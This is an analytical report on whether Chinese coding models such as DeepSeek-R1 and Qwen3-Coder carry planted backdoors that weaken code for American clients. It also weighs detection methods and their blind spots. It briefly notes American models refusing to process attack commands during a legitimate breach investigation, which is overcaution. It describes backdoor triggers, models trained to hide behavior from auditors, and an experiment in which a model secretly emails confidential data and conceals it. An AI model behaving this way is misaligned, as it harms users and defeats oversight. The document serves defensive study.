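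Where possible, the team should attack running apps, as Hirundo did. If it needs an AI judge, it should first remove the client's name from the code, including comments and page titles. The team should classify the result of every request as refused, broken, hackable or free of known holes.

### Changing the client

If the gap for the American defense contractor holds up, investigators can change the description one piece at a time. They can request code for a restaurant in Ohio to see whether the gap remains without the military work, and for a Brazilian defense contractor to see whether it depends on the country. If the Brazilian firm gets code as weak as the American one and only the Chinese firm gets better code, the model favors China rather than singling out the United States. A saboteur could have chosen that pattern, but training on better examples for Chinese companies would also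 produce it.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political refusals, uses a design that would also work for code. It compares refusals when the same political activity is set in China and in another country, and predicts that Chinese models will refuse the Chinese version more often. It also predicts more refusals for organizing collective action than for stating opinions, even when the action supports the government.

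That last prediction could distinguish between two of the accidental explanations. An app for organizing a pro-Beijing rally serves no group that the model is likely to have learned a bias against, but the model may still partly refuse to help a crowd gather. Weak code for the rally would therefore suggest partial refusal, while weak code for the Islamic State but not for the rally would suggest a learned bias.

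Synonyms are not a fully reliable test, because planted triggers differ in how exact the wording must be. The planted triggers that Souly and colleagues tested mostly ignored similar phrases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a trigger of five tokens (words or pieces of words) in several models and found that fragments of it could also work. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also worked on backdoored Llama and Qwen models. So if a model writes worse code for clients in both Tibet and Lhasa, the cause could be either a planted trigger or an accident.

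Testing meaningless fragments of the prompt may reveal more. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a vertical bar from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. A model that associates Tibetans with trouble should react to the word "Lhasa" but not to a stray punctuation mark. If a meaningless fragment also makes the model write weaker code, the model may have memorized a specific string. This would not prove that someone planted a backdoor, because accidental triggers can also depend on formatting.

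### Comparing models

Investigators should give the same prompts to models from other countries, since a slant in a Chinese model may also appear in an American one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. If an American model also wrote worse code for a Tibetan bank, the most likely cause would be something in the web text that developers in both countries use.

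CrowdStrike already has data that could test this. It ran two Western open models, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters, through the same 30,250 prompts as R1, but published their rates of insecure code only for prompts without a trigger.

Some developers also release a *base model*, the version that comes out of pretraining. If the base model already writes weaker code for American contractors, the cause is in the pretraining text. It could be ordinary associations from the web or documents that someone planted there. If the gap appears only after post-training, the developer's own examples and scoring are the more likely source. Base models are poor at following instructions, so testers would have to give them an unfinished file with the client's name in the license notice and let them continue it.

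This comparison has been useful for studying censorship. In *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights*, the pseudonymous researcher s314 traced the political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and reported that the base version already had the facts. The censorship must therefore have come from post-training.

Successive releases are harder to interpret. A random quirk should come and go as the developer changes its training data, so the same gap in three generations of Qwen would need a more lasting cause. That cause could be sabotage, but it could also be China's content rules and the political training they encourage, which last just as long. A gap that disappeared after bad publicity would also be ambiguous, because an innocent developer would fix it too.

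Investigators could also compare related models. The smaller, Llama-based R1 was trained on answers from R1. If it has the same fault, as CrowdStrike says, the cause is unlikely to be in R1's pretraining text, unless those answers somehow passed the fault on. If DeepSeek released the answers, investigators could check them for the fault.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

An investigator who doesn't suspect a particular trigger can't try every possible one. A typical model has a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over 10²² possible five-token triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that narrows the search by using the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that created the backdoor.

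The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's request and lets the model continue. It does this under 510 different settings. The model often produces text from its training data, including examples that contain the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
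3. It puts fragments of those strings in front of ordinary requests and watches how the model processes them. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal. The rest of the request also pays little attention to it, in the technical sense that the model draws little information from the trigger when it processes the other words.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behavior.

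The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models in which a date trigger caused insecure code. In one of those five, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

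Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18. Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives, so scanning them all would produce about 1,500 false alarms even at a rate of 1 percent.

The scanner would also probably have missed the gaps that CrowdStrike and Hirundo reported. It classifies a coding model as backdoored only if a candidate trigger raises the share of vulnerable programs by more than 100 percent:

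change = (rate with trigger − rate without) / rate without.

The relative increase is 0.082 / 0.19, or 43 percent, for CrowdStrike's Tibet prompt and 0.11 / 0.59, or 19 percent, for Hirundo's two contractors. A rate that starts at 59 percent can't double, so no trigger could raise it enough to reach the threshold. A lower threshold would catch smaller effects, but more clean models would fail because of chance or harmless changes in wording.

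Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with context or train the model to ignore inexact versions of a fixed one. A trigger such as "the client is American" may have no single string to recover, because a model can infer it from a license notice, an address or a spelling. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned the backdoor from examples rather than from scores.

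Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed the investigator already knows the bad behavior and wants to find what triggers it. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed on more realistic models.

The table compares these methods with several others. BAIT and ICLScan are earlier scanners that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran on their own backdoored models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it runs. The results for probes come from studies cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

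| Method | Reported result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 fixed-phrase backdoors and 5 of 6 code backdoors; no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-phrase test | Triggers that vary with context, small effects, backdoors that leave no memorized examples |
| BAIT | 43 to 92 percent of backdoored models, depending on the model family | Backdoors without a fixed output, including insecure code |
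| ICLScan | 0 to 67 percent, depending on the model family | Behavior that the tester can't describe in advance |
| Probes | More than 99 percent AUROC in models with planted backdoors | Triggers that never appear while the probe is running |
| Reconstructing a trigger from its meaning | Success in simple models, failure in realistic ones | Realistic backdoors |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen triggered case than to a randomly chosen normal one. Probes usually require someone to supply prompts that set off the backdoor. That is less of a problem here, because investigators already have suspected triggers, such as the phrase "for a US defense contractor". They could run a probe on Qwen3-Coder with and without the phrase in the prompt.

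Investigators would still have to check what the probe had detected. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) planted harmless triggers that made two models continue English text in French or German. They then broke the models' internal activity into thousands of features and found many that reliably became active when a trigger appeared. But switching these features off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. A feature that responds to "Falun Gong" may likewise only register the subject. To show that it causes weak code, investigators would have to switch it off and find that the code improves.

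### Audits for hidden behavior

Investigators can also look for hidden behavior without assuming that it has a trigger. Researchers have practiced this on models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviors. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, along with an AI agent that investigates them using different sets of tools. Many of the models were also trained not to disclose their hidden behavior.

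The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the suspect model. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not help the auditing agent find more. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with those that use only its answers. This is encouraging for anyone auditing a model through a website, though prompts can reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains its trigger.

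How well an audit worked also depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the behavior. Models that learned it from made-up documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession also made auditing harder. An outsider doesn't know which methods a Chinese lab would have used, so an audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

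Some backdoors may also be impossible to find by inspection. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a mathematical result by Goldwasser and colleagues that some machine learning models can contain backdoors that are undetectable even to an inspector with all the weights. The result isn't specific to language models, and it is unclear how far it extends to them. Willison (2025) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's more practical argument that nobody can conclusively rule out backdoors in an open-weight model while its training data remain closed.

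A positive result could be much more informative. Microsoft's scanner first extracts pieces of a model's training data. If it made Qwen3-Coder produce an example in which an American contractor asks for a login page and gets one with a security flaw, investigators would have something close to a record of what the model was trained on. They would still need to find out who wrote the example, because poisoned data can also get into training by accident, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note.

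### Removing the censorship and testing the code again

If censorship training causes the weak code, removing the censorship should improve the code. Hirundo tried this by retraining Qwen3-Coder. By the company's figures, the model's censorship score fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent, and all but one of the gaps in code security between clients were no longer statistically significant.

The two problems may have a common cause, since the same retraining fixed both, but it could also have fixed them separately. Souly and colleagues found that further training weakens some planted backdoors, so the retraining could have weakened a code backdoor unrelated to the censorship. It could also have changed how the model writes all its code. If Hirundo's training examples covered the treatment of clients as well as political answers, an improvement in both would be even less surprising.

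A control model would help separate these possibilities. Hirundo could give another copy of Qwen3-Coder the same amount of training on subjects unrelated to politics, leaving the censorship in place. If the code gap disappeared from that copy too, the censorship would probably not be the cause. If the gap disappeared only from the uncensored copy, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

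The loss of statistical significance is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the retrained model wrote hackable apps for 68 percent of American contractors and 61 percent of Chinese ones. With 190 apps for each, as in Hirundo's original test, the seven-point gap would not be significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −3 to 17 points, which includes both zero and the original gap of 11.

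Investigators should therefore test the change in the gap directly. With 190 apps per client from each version, even a fall from 11 points to zero would not be statistically significant. About 600 would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall. If a team decided in advance that a gap of under three points was too small to matter, it would need about 4,600 apps per client to show that the retrained model's gap was that small.

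Other researchers have removed censorship without retraining the whole model. Interpretic edited Qwen3.8-27B and reported that its censorship rate fell from 86.7 to 3.5 percent. Multiverse Computing (2026), a company that sells altered models, released versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B after removing restrictions from the weights. The company says that, on its own benchmark, these versions answer political questions about as often as models without such restrictions, but a model that answers more often doesn't necessarily answer truthfully.

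These edited models would be useful for a code test because their developers changed less. Qwen3.5-9B may be the cleanest candidate, since s314 describes its censorship as a small circuit that can be found and switched off. One author did that work with AI assistance, and it needs checking. But if the circuit works as described, investigators could have the model write apps for different clients with the circuit off, then repeat the test with it on. They would first have to establish that this model has a code gap.

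Investigators could also test in the other direction, by applying a method designed to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one such method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed planted backdoors more successfully than ordinary safety training and did not require knowledge of the trigger. If this training closed the code gap in Qwen3-Coder but left the censorship unchanged, the two would be more likely to have separate causes.

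### Training an American model on Chinese answers

CTGT, a San Francisco company, asked instead whether a censored model passes its censorship to another model through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Semafor, CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to produce the training data, then compared the two models on 152 pairs of similar prompts, with only one prompt in each pair about China. AI models from four American labs judged the answers.

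*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by CTGT founder Cyril Gorlla, describes distilling a DeepSeek model into GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, through training on finance. The DeepSeek model's treatment of the two kinds of prompt differed by about 45 percentage points. After the training, GPT-OSS-120B stayed within one point of its original version.

CTGT had thought the student might absorb some censorship even from unrelated answers, so the result is good news for a bank that wants to train a model on DeepSeek's financial reasoning. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not remove anything from a Chinese model, so the result does little to explain how Qwen3-Coder came to write weaker code.

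It does make the smaller R1 model harder to explain. That model also has an American base, yet Rager and colleagues found political refusals in it, and CrowdStrike reported the code effect. Perhaps DeepSeek's training examples for that model included political questions and CTGT's did not. Investigators could test this idea with code by training two copies of an American model on Qwen3-Coder's programs. One copy would get only programs for unnamed clients, and the other would also get programs for American and Chinese contractors. If only the second copy developed a gap, buyers who distill Chinese models could avoid the problem by leaving clients' names out of the training examples.

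### Signs of intent

Even if all these tests point to a real gap that began in post-training, somebody could have caused it by accident. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* calls it a "smoking gun" that political context alone determined whether R1's code had basic protections, but both a backdoor and a political side effect would produce that pattern. Evidence of intent has to be something that a saboteur would want and an accident would be unlikely to produce.

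Investigators could examine the flaws themselves. A spy who wants to break into many American companies would benefit from a security hole that appears reliably, escapes review and is hard for anyone else to use. The flaws in CrowdStrike's examples were passwords written into the program, an administrator's page open to everyone and code that wouldn't run. Any criminal could exploit the first two, and a client would notice the last. Hirundo also did not find holes that appeared reliably for the American contractor and rarely for the Chinese one.

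Hirundo could learn more by sorting the successful attacks by type. If the extra flaws in the American contractor's apps were the same mix that Qwen3-Coder produces for everyone, carelessness would be the simpler explanation. If nearly all of them were one unusual flaw that rarely appeared for other clients, sabotage would become more plausible.

Another task in Booz Allen's test asked models to find ten known flaws in an app of about 700 lines. Investigators could adapt it by asking Qwen3-Coder to review the apps it wrote for both contractors. A saboteur would want the model to overlook the security hole it had left in the American contractor's code. If the model had left the hole through carelessness, it would have no particular reason to miss it there but find the same hole in the Chinese contractor's code.

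The choice of trigger gives some evidence against sabotage, at least for R1. "Falun Gong" and "Tibet" are among the first words anyone would test in a Chinese model, so they would be poor triggers for a hidden backdoor. R1 also often refused to write code for Falun Gong. A refusal alerts the client and leaves no code in which to plant a flaw. A US defense contractor would be a more valuable target, and Qwen3-Coder's behavior with that trigger is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

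Lennart Heim, the AI researcher who pointed out that license notices can reveal a client, considers deliberate triggers of this kind implausible. A skeptic could reply that a competent saboteur would make the flaw look accidental so that the developer could deny planting it.

One precedent for deniable flaws comes from the United States. Kaplan describes Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and NIST approved in 2006. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. The standard contained two unexplained constants, and anyone who knew a secret number connecting them could predict the generator's output after seeing about 32 bytes of it. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested it was real, and NIST withdrew the standard the following year.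 Kaplan cautions that none of this has been definitively confirmed.

The case shows that a flaw can look innocent for years and still be deliberate. It also shows that a well-designed backdoor restricts who can use it. This one required a secret number, whereas anyone can use an open administrator's page. But in 2012, someone replaced the constant in firewalls made by Juniper and used the weakness for their own spying.

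The reply to Heim is right that innocent-looking flaws can't clear a developer, but it can accommodate almost any result. If both crude and subtle flaws can be explained as sabotage, either disguised or done well, no test of the code could count against the sabotage theory. To be useful, the theory has to predict something we wouldn't expect from carelessness, such as one unusual hole for a particular kind of client, or a reviewer that misses only that hole. Until someone finds such a pattern, Heim's view fits the published flaws better.

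Records or witnesses could provide stronger evidence than any test of the code. The best evidence would be training examples that pair American clients with flawed programs, a scoring rule that rewards security holes in code for some clients, or an engineer who describes the instructions. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any government gives its labs a ready-made backdoor and found none. Semafor likewise says that no solid evidence has confirmed the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. An operation known to few people might leave no public trace, but planting a backdoor in several widely used models would involve engineers, data and test results, any of which could expose it.

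### How far the published studies have got

The table applies these tests to the three sets of code results. A dash means that no published result has come to light.

| Test | CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | Booz Allen, five models | Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan published in advance | – | – | – |
| Enough runs for the reported gap | No for the Tibet prompt | Unclear | Not quite: 190 apps per contractor, about 300 needed |
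| Attacks on running apps | No, an AI judge | Unclear | Yes |
| Repeat by another team | Tried, with no effect found | Partly, by Hirundo for Qwen3-Coder | – |
| Other disfavored groups | Run, most rates unpublished | Run, code scores unpublished | One, a Hong Kong democracy group |
| Unrelated clients | Run, few details published | Run, code scores unpublished | Yes |
| Models from other countries | Run, rates with triggers unpublished | One American model | – |
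| Base and post-trained versions | – | – | – |
| Search of the weights for a trigger | – | – | – |
| Retest after removing censorship | – | – | Yes, by Hirundo itself |
| Training records or insiders | – | – | – |

The easiest first step would be to publish data that already exist. CrowdStrike could publish R1's rate for the Islamic State and the Western models' rates for every client. Booz Allen could publish Qwen3-Coder's scores for the Chinese government agency. An outside team could then repeat Hirundo's test with more apps and more kinds of tasks. Searching the weights makes more sense after that, once investigators know which phrase to look into.

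Comparisons with newer models have become harder. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Chinese developers were openly reducing their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks while improving the models' defensive skills. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

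Such changes could affect code security without any hidden purpose. A model trained on less material about attacks may be worse at anticipating them, so it could write less secure code for everyone. It may also have been trained to be cautious around power plants, government networks and the military, the clients investigators most want to test. A new gap in code security between an American defense contractor and other clients could therefore come from an openly stated safety policy. Better defensive training could also close an old gap, making it look as if the developer had quietly removed a backdoor.

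A Chinese contractor in the same line of work remains a useful control, because a general restriction on military work should affect both contractors. Investigators should also compare each new model's overall rate of flaws with its predecessor's before they look at particular clients. They may not be able to do this privately for every model, because Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without the weights, so outsiders can't run or edit it. But anyone who kept a copy of the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder weights, which predate these changes, can still run the missing tests on the models that raised the suspicion.

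## Whether censorship makes hidden sabotage more likely

The code tests do not show whether anyone planted the weaknesses they found. Several analysts instead treat what censorship shows about Chinese developers and their government as a reason to expect hidden sabotage.

### The argument from censorship to sabotage

To plant a backdoor, a government needs some influence over a model's training, a developer willing to do the work, and a model that can behave differently depending on the subject. Censorship in DeepSeek-R1 suggests that all three exist. A company that can train a model to recognize a question about Taiwan and give a stock answer could also train one to recognize an American power company and put a vulnerability in the company's software.

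Remler (2026) makes the political half of this argument in *Red Lines*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He writes that in China "any company can function as an instrument of state power" and that none has "the legal basis or political space to refuse when the party asks". He cites the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organizations and citizens to help with intelligence work. Remler expects ideology and security weaknesses to spread together as other countries adopt Chinese models, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This makes the link to sabotage less direct, because a weakness that spreads without any action by Beijing could be an accident.

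Fedasiuk (2026) cites the same law in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* and warns that companies building on Chinese models without checking them inherit any "deliberately engineered backdoors" the models might contain. A model with such a backdoor could still pass the leading safety benchmarks.

Kaplan, whose company Origin sells software that monitors AI agents, argues that the content rules led to the censorship in R1's weights, and that this censorship shows developers could plant something worse. "The mechanism exists, the artifact is unauditable," he writes. But he thinks that whether anyone forces developers to use that mechanism doesn't matter to someone defending a network, and he says the same logic applies to Western labs. Booz Allen argues that the political refusals themselves give China "a quiet lever to shape the work of anyone using Chinese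 LLMs".

The recent cuts to Chinese models' hacking skills add some support to the case. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the cuts followed a government proposal to ban exports of such technology. If the proposal caused them, the state can influence a model's technical skills as well as its political answers. But Tencent's chief AI scientist gave a different reason, which was that models would soon be capable of real harm. American companies have also restricted their most capable hacking models.

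### Models known to be Chinese

All this shows that a Chinese developer could plant a backdoor. Whether censorship makes it more likely that one did depends on how often developers with clean models also censor. The *likelihood ratio* makes this comparison by dividing the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a ratio of 10 makes them ten times as high.

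Suppose a buyer knows that a model is Chinese and puts the chance of a backdoor at 5 percent. This figure and the others in the calculation are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If 99 percent of backdoored Chinese models censor and 95 percent of clean ones do, then

likelihood ratio = 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04.

When the model refuses a question about Tiananmen, the buyer's estimate of the chance of hidden sabotage should rise from 5 percent to 5.2 percent. It should rise to 20 percent only if about one in five clean Chinese models censor, which is hard to believe because the content rules apply to every company that offers a model to the Chinese public.

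The amount of censorship varies more and could in principle tell Chinese models apart. Naseh and colleagues found heavy censorship in the weights of R1 and almost none in those of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Heavy censorship might indicate close ties to the state. If 60 percent of backdoored models and 50 percent of clean ones censored heavily, finding heavy censorship would raise the estimated probability of a backdoor from 5 to 5.9 percent.

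But a saboteur who wants foreign companies to adopt a model has a reason to keep its censorship light, because heavy censorship puts buyers off and attracts auditors. If only 40 percent of backdoored models censored heavily, finding heavy censorship would lower the estimate to 4 percent. No backdoor has been confirmed in any Chinese model, so nobody can say whether heavy censorship should raise or lower suspicion.

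Someone who finds the argument convincing could reply that censorship is evidence about the government behind all Chinese models, rather than a way to distinguish between them. This is partly right, because a person who had assumed that Chinese developers worked free of state influence should become more suspicious on learning about the content rules, but only once. A buyer who already thinks sabotage is more likely in Chinese models because of the state's power over companies has probably taken the rules into account, and would count them twice by raising that estimate with each new refusal.

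Governments don't seem to need content rules to plant backdoors. The best-known suspected backdoor in an encryption standard came from the US National Security Agency.

### Models of unknown origin

Censorship is more informative when a buyer doesn't know where a model came from. This happens because companies adapt and rename Chinese models, and the customer may see only the new name.

Suppose that 40 percent of the models a buyer might receive are Chinese. Suppose also that 90 percent of Chinese models and 3 percent of others refuse political questions about China in English. In Chinese, suppose that 90 percent of Chinese models and 50 percent of others give Beijing-friendly answers. Suppose the buyer sees a 5 percent chance of a backdoor in a Chinese model and a 1 percent chance in any other. The table shows how these estimates would change. All figures are illustrative.

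| What the buyer learns | Chance the model is Chinese | Chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 2.6% |
| It refuses political questions in English | 95% | 4.8% |
| It gives Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese | 55% | 3.2% |
| It answers political questions in English | 6% | 1.3% |
| Its files show that it is Chinese | 100% | 5% |

A refusal in English nearly doubles the buyer's estimate of the chance of hidden sabotage, but only because the buyer already thought Chinese models were riskier. A buyer who put the chance at 3 percent for every country's models would stay at 3 percent after the refusal. The estimate also can't rise above the 5 percent that the buyer assigned to Chinese models. If the model's files already show that it is Chinese, the refusal barely changes the estimate.

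Osmonbekov reports that American models also give slanted answers in Chinese, so such answers are a poor guide to a model's origin. The absence of refusals could also mislead a buyer. In the distillation experiment by the company CTGT, the DeepSeek model replied that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, according to Semafor. A second model, trained on DeepSeek's answers, replied that evidence shows China held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A censorship test would not reveal that the second model had learned from DeepSeek, and a decensored Chinese model could pass the same test.

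### What any developer could do

Training a model to behave differently on certain subjects takes little money or skill. Kaplan trained a very small Qwen model to do this on his own desktop computer, using about 200 examples, all generated by another model. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. In the other half, a user mentioned something confidential, such as a compound's code name, and the model secretly emailed the information to an outside address before giving a helpful answer.

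In a test run, the trained model did the same with a researcher's confidential drug data. Its answer didn't mention the email, which was never really sent because Kaplan had given the model a fake email tool. He warns that the model is deliberately weak and may not always work. But if one person can build a rough version at home, a developer's ability to build a better one is very little evidence that it has.

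American developers also train their models to refuse certain subjects. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack because American frontier models had refused to process the attack commands, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). Those refusals depended on the subject of the request and hindered a legitimate investigation, but few people would take them as a sign that American models contain backdoors.

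Chinese officials have raised similar suspicions about American technology. The newsletter Lingua Sinica reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, over possible backdoors in its chips. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cybersecurity risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen cited what the models can do but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. An American reader who doesn't accept those capabilities as proof of an attack should judge the argument about Chinese models by the same standard.

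### Motive and the cost of discovery

A spy agency would have good reasons to want a backdoor in a popular model. Chinese models write software for companies that Chinese intelligence would like to break into. Some of those companies run the models on their own machines, where a Chinese firm can't read their requests but a backdoor could still reach them.

The government could get information from many other users more easily. Fedasiuk points out that anyone who uses DeepSeek's own service sends their requests to servers in China, and a single request to the V3 model can include up to 100,000 words. A startup that builds a coding assistant on that service sends pieces of its private code with every request. Under the intelligence law, the state could ask DeepSeek for this material without tampering with the model. So the case for a backdoor is strongest for the minority of targets that are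 valuable, use Chinese models and run them on their own computers.

China's commercial strategy gives it a motive to spread its models, but also a motive to keep them free of sabotage. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a plan to give the weights away, sell services around them and profit from the resulting dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee likewise call open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. A supplier can later put pressure on customers who depend on it, but they are more likely to stay if they trust it.

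The developers have a lot to lose. The business news site KrASIA reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, with over three billion downloads, and that DeepSeek accounted for 27 percent of use on OpenRouter. A confirmed backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models would cast doubt on all the others. Such distrust can be expensive, as it was with the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying their equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, but the United States later spent billions of dollars to remove it.

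A backdoor is also riskier for the saboteur in open weights than in a hosted service. A company can change a hosted model quickly, or serve a harmful version to one customer and a clean version to everyone else, but it can't recall weights that others have already downloaded. Anyone who keeps a copy of R1 can search it with better tools in 2030 and might find evidence of a trigger that was undetectable at release.

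These costs deter sabotage less if the government makes the decision, because the company would bear most of the commercial damage. Chinese firms have also already lost some business because of suspicion. The Department of Homeland Security's order to remove DeepSeek products shows that a developer can lose government customers without a proven backdoor. But Chinese companies still have many foreign customers, in Asia and elsewhere, and would lose far more business if the suspicion were confirmed.

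Complying with the content rules also differs from taking part in a secret operation. A company that censors its model gets permission to offer it to the Chinese public, does the same work as its competitors, and can tell its engineers why. A company that plants a backdoor gets no license for it and has to hide the work from most of its staff. Remler may be right that a company could not refuse a secret request to plant one. But its willingness to follow a published rule that every competitor also follows is poor evidence about whether anyone has made that request.

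### Refusals and weak code in four models

If censorship and sabotage came from the same pressure on developers, the models that refuse most might also write the weakest code for American clients. Booz Allen measured refusals and code vulnerabilities in four Chinese models. The table ranks the models on each measure, with 1 for the most refusals or the largest increase in vulnerabilities when the client was a US agency.

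| Model | Refusals of China-related government tasks | Rank | Change in vulnerability score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | 1 | +20% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 2 | +130% | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | 4 | +5% | 3 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well the two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. With n models and squared differences that add up to 4,

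ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

A correlation of 0.6 supports no conclusion with only four models, though it would be interesting in a large sample. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and five of those would give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 21 percent of the time. Even a perfect match would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

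Small changes in the measurements could also change the correlation a lot. Kimi and DeepSeek differ by only five percentage points in the change to their code. If a repeat of the test put Kimi slightly ahead of DeepSeek, the correlation would rise to 0.8. Using the percentages instead of the ranks gives a correlation of only 0.34, because Qwen3-Coder has a huge increase but a middling refusal rate. To detect a true correlation of 0.6 reliably, a researcher would need about 20 models, preferably from many different developers.

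Even a strong correlation between refusals and weaker code wouldn't favor sabotage as the explanation, since heavier political training could accidentally cause both. A saboteur could put a backdoor in a heavily censored model or in one that hardly censors.

Booz Allen could learn more by comparing clients within each model. It tested 27 versions of the system prompt, and its appendix reports that the same model can refuse a client on one attempt and write weak code for it on the next. The company could check whether the clients each model refuses most often also get its weakest code. That would give 27 data points per model instead of one, and it would avoid the differences in overall coding skill that make the four models hard to compare.

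### What the lack of a documented backdoor is worth

By August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to Shopifreaks' summary of an article by Viola Zhou for the news site Rest of World. *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the wider dispute.

The main findings since then have not changed that. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) covered Hirundo's result for Qwen3-Coder in October. Neither that result nor Qwen's attempted upload in Cohere's test established that anyone had planted a backdoor. The House committees' November report has a classified annex, which outsiders can't assess.

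Fedasiuk cites a much larger number from the company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That is a good reason to scan downloads. But Hugging Face hosts models from all over the world, and a suspicious file is different from a hidden behavior trained into the weights of a developer's official release.

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a backdoor if one existed. Let p be the starting estimate and d the share of backdoors that the search would find. If the search never raises a false alarm, the estimate after it finds nothing is

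p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If 50 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, p is 5 percent. A search that finds 30 percent of backdoors would catch 15 and miss 35, which is about 3.6 percent of the 985 models it passes. A search that finds 90 percent would miss five, and the estimate for the 955 models it passes would fall to about 0.5 percent.

The searches so far are probably closer to the weaker case. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer analyzed DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors. One of the company's researchers added that a model installed on a customer's own computers would not send data to China by itself. That is true of a model that only writes text, but Kaplan's experiment shows that it is less reassuring for an agent that can send email or run commands. No one appears to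 have published results from running Microsoft's trigger scanner on the leading Chinese models, and the scanner could miss a trigger that varies with context.

Repeated searches for backdoors help only if they cover different topics. If two independent searches would each find 30 percent of backdoors and both find nothing, a 5 percent estimate that a model has one would fall to about 2.5 percent. If both teams test only Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong, the second search adds little.

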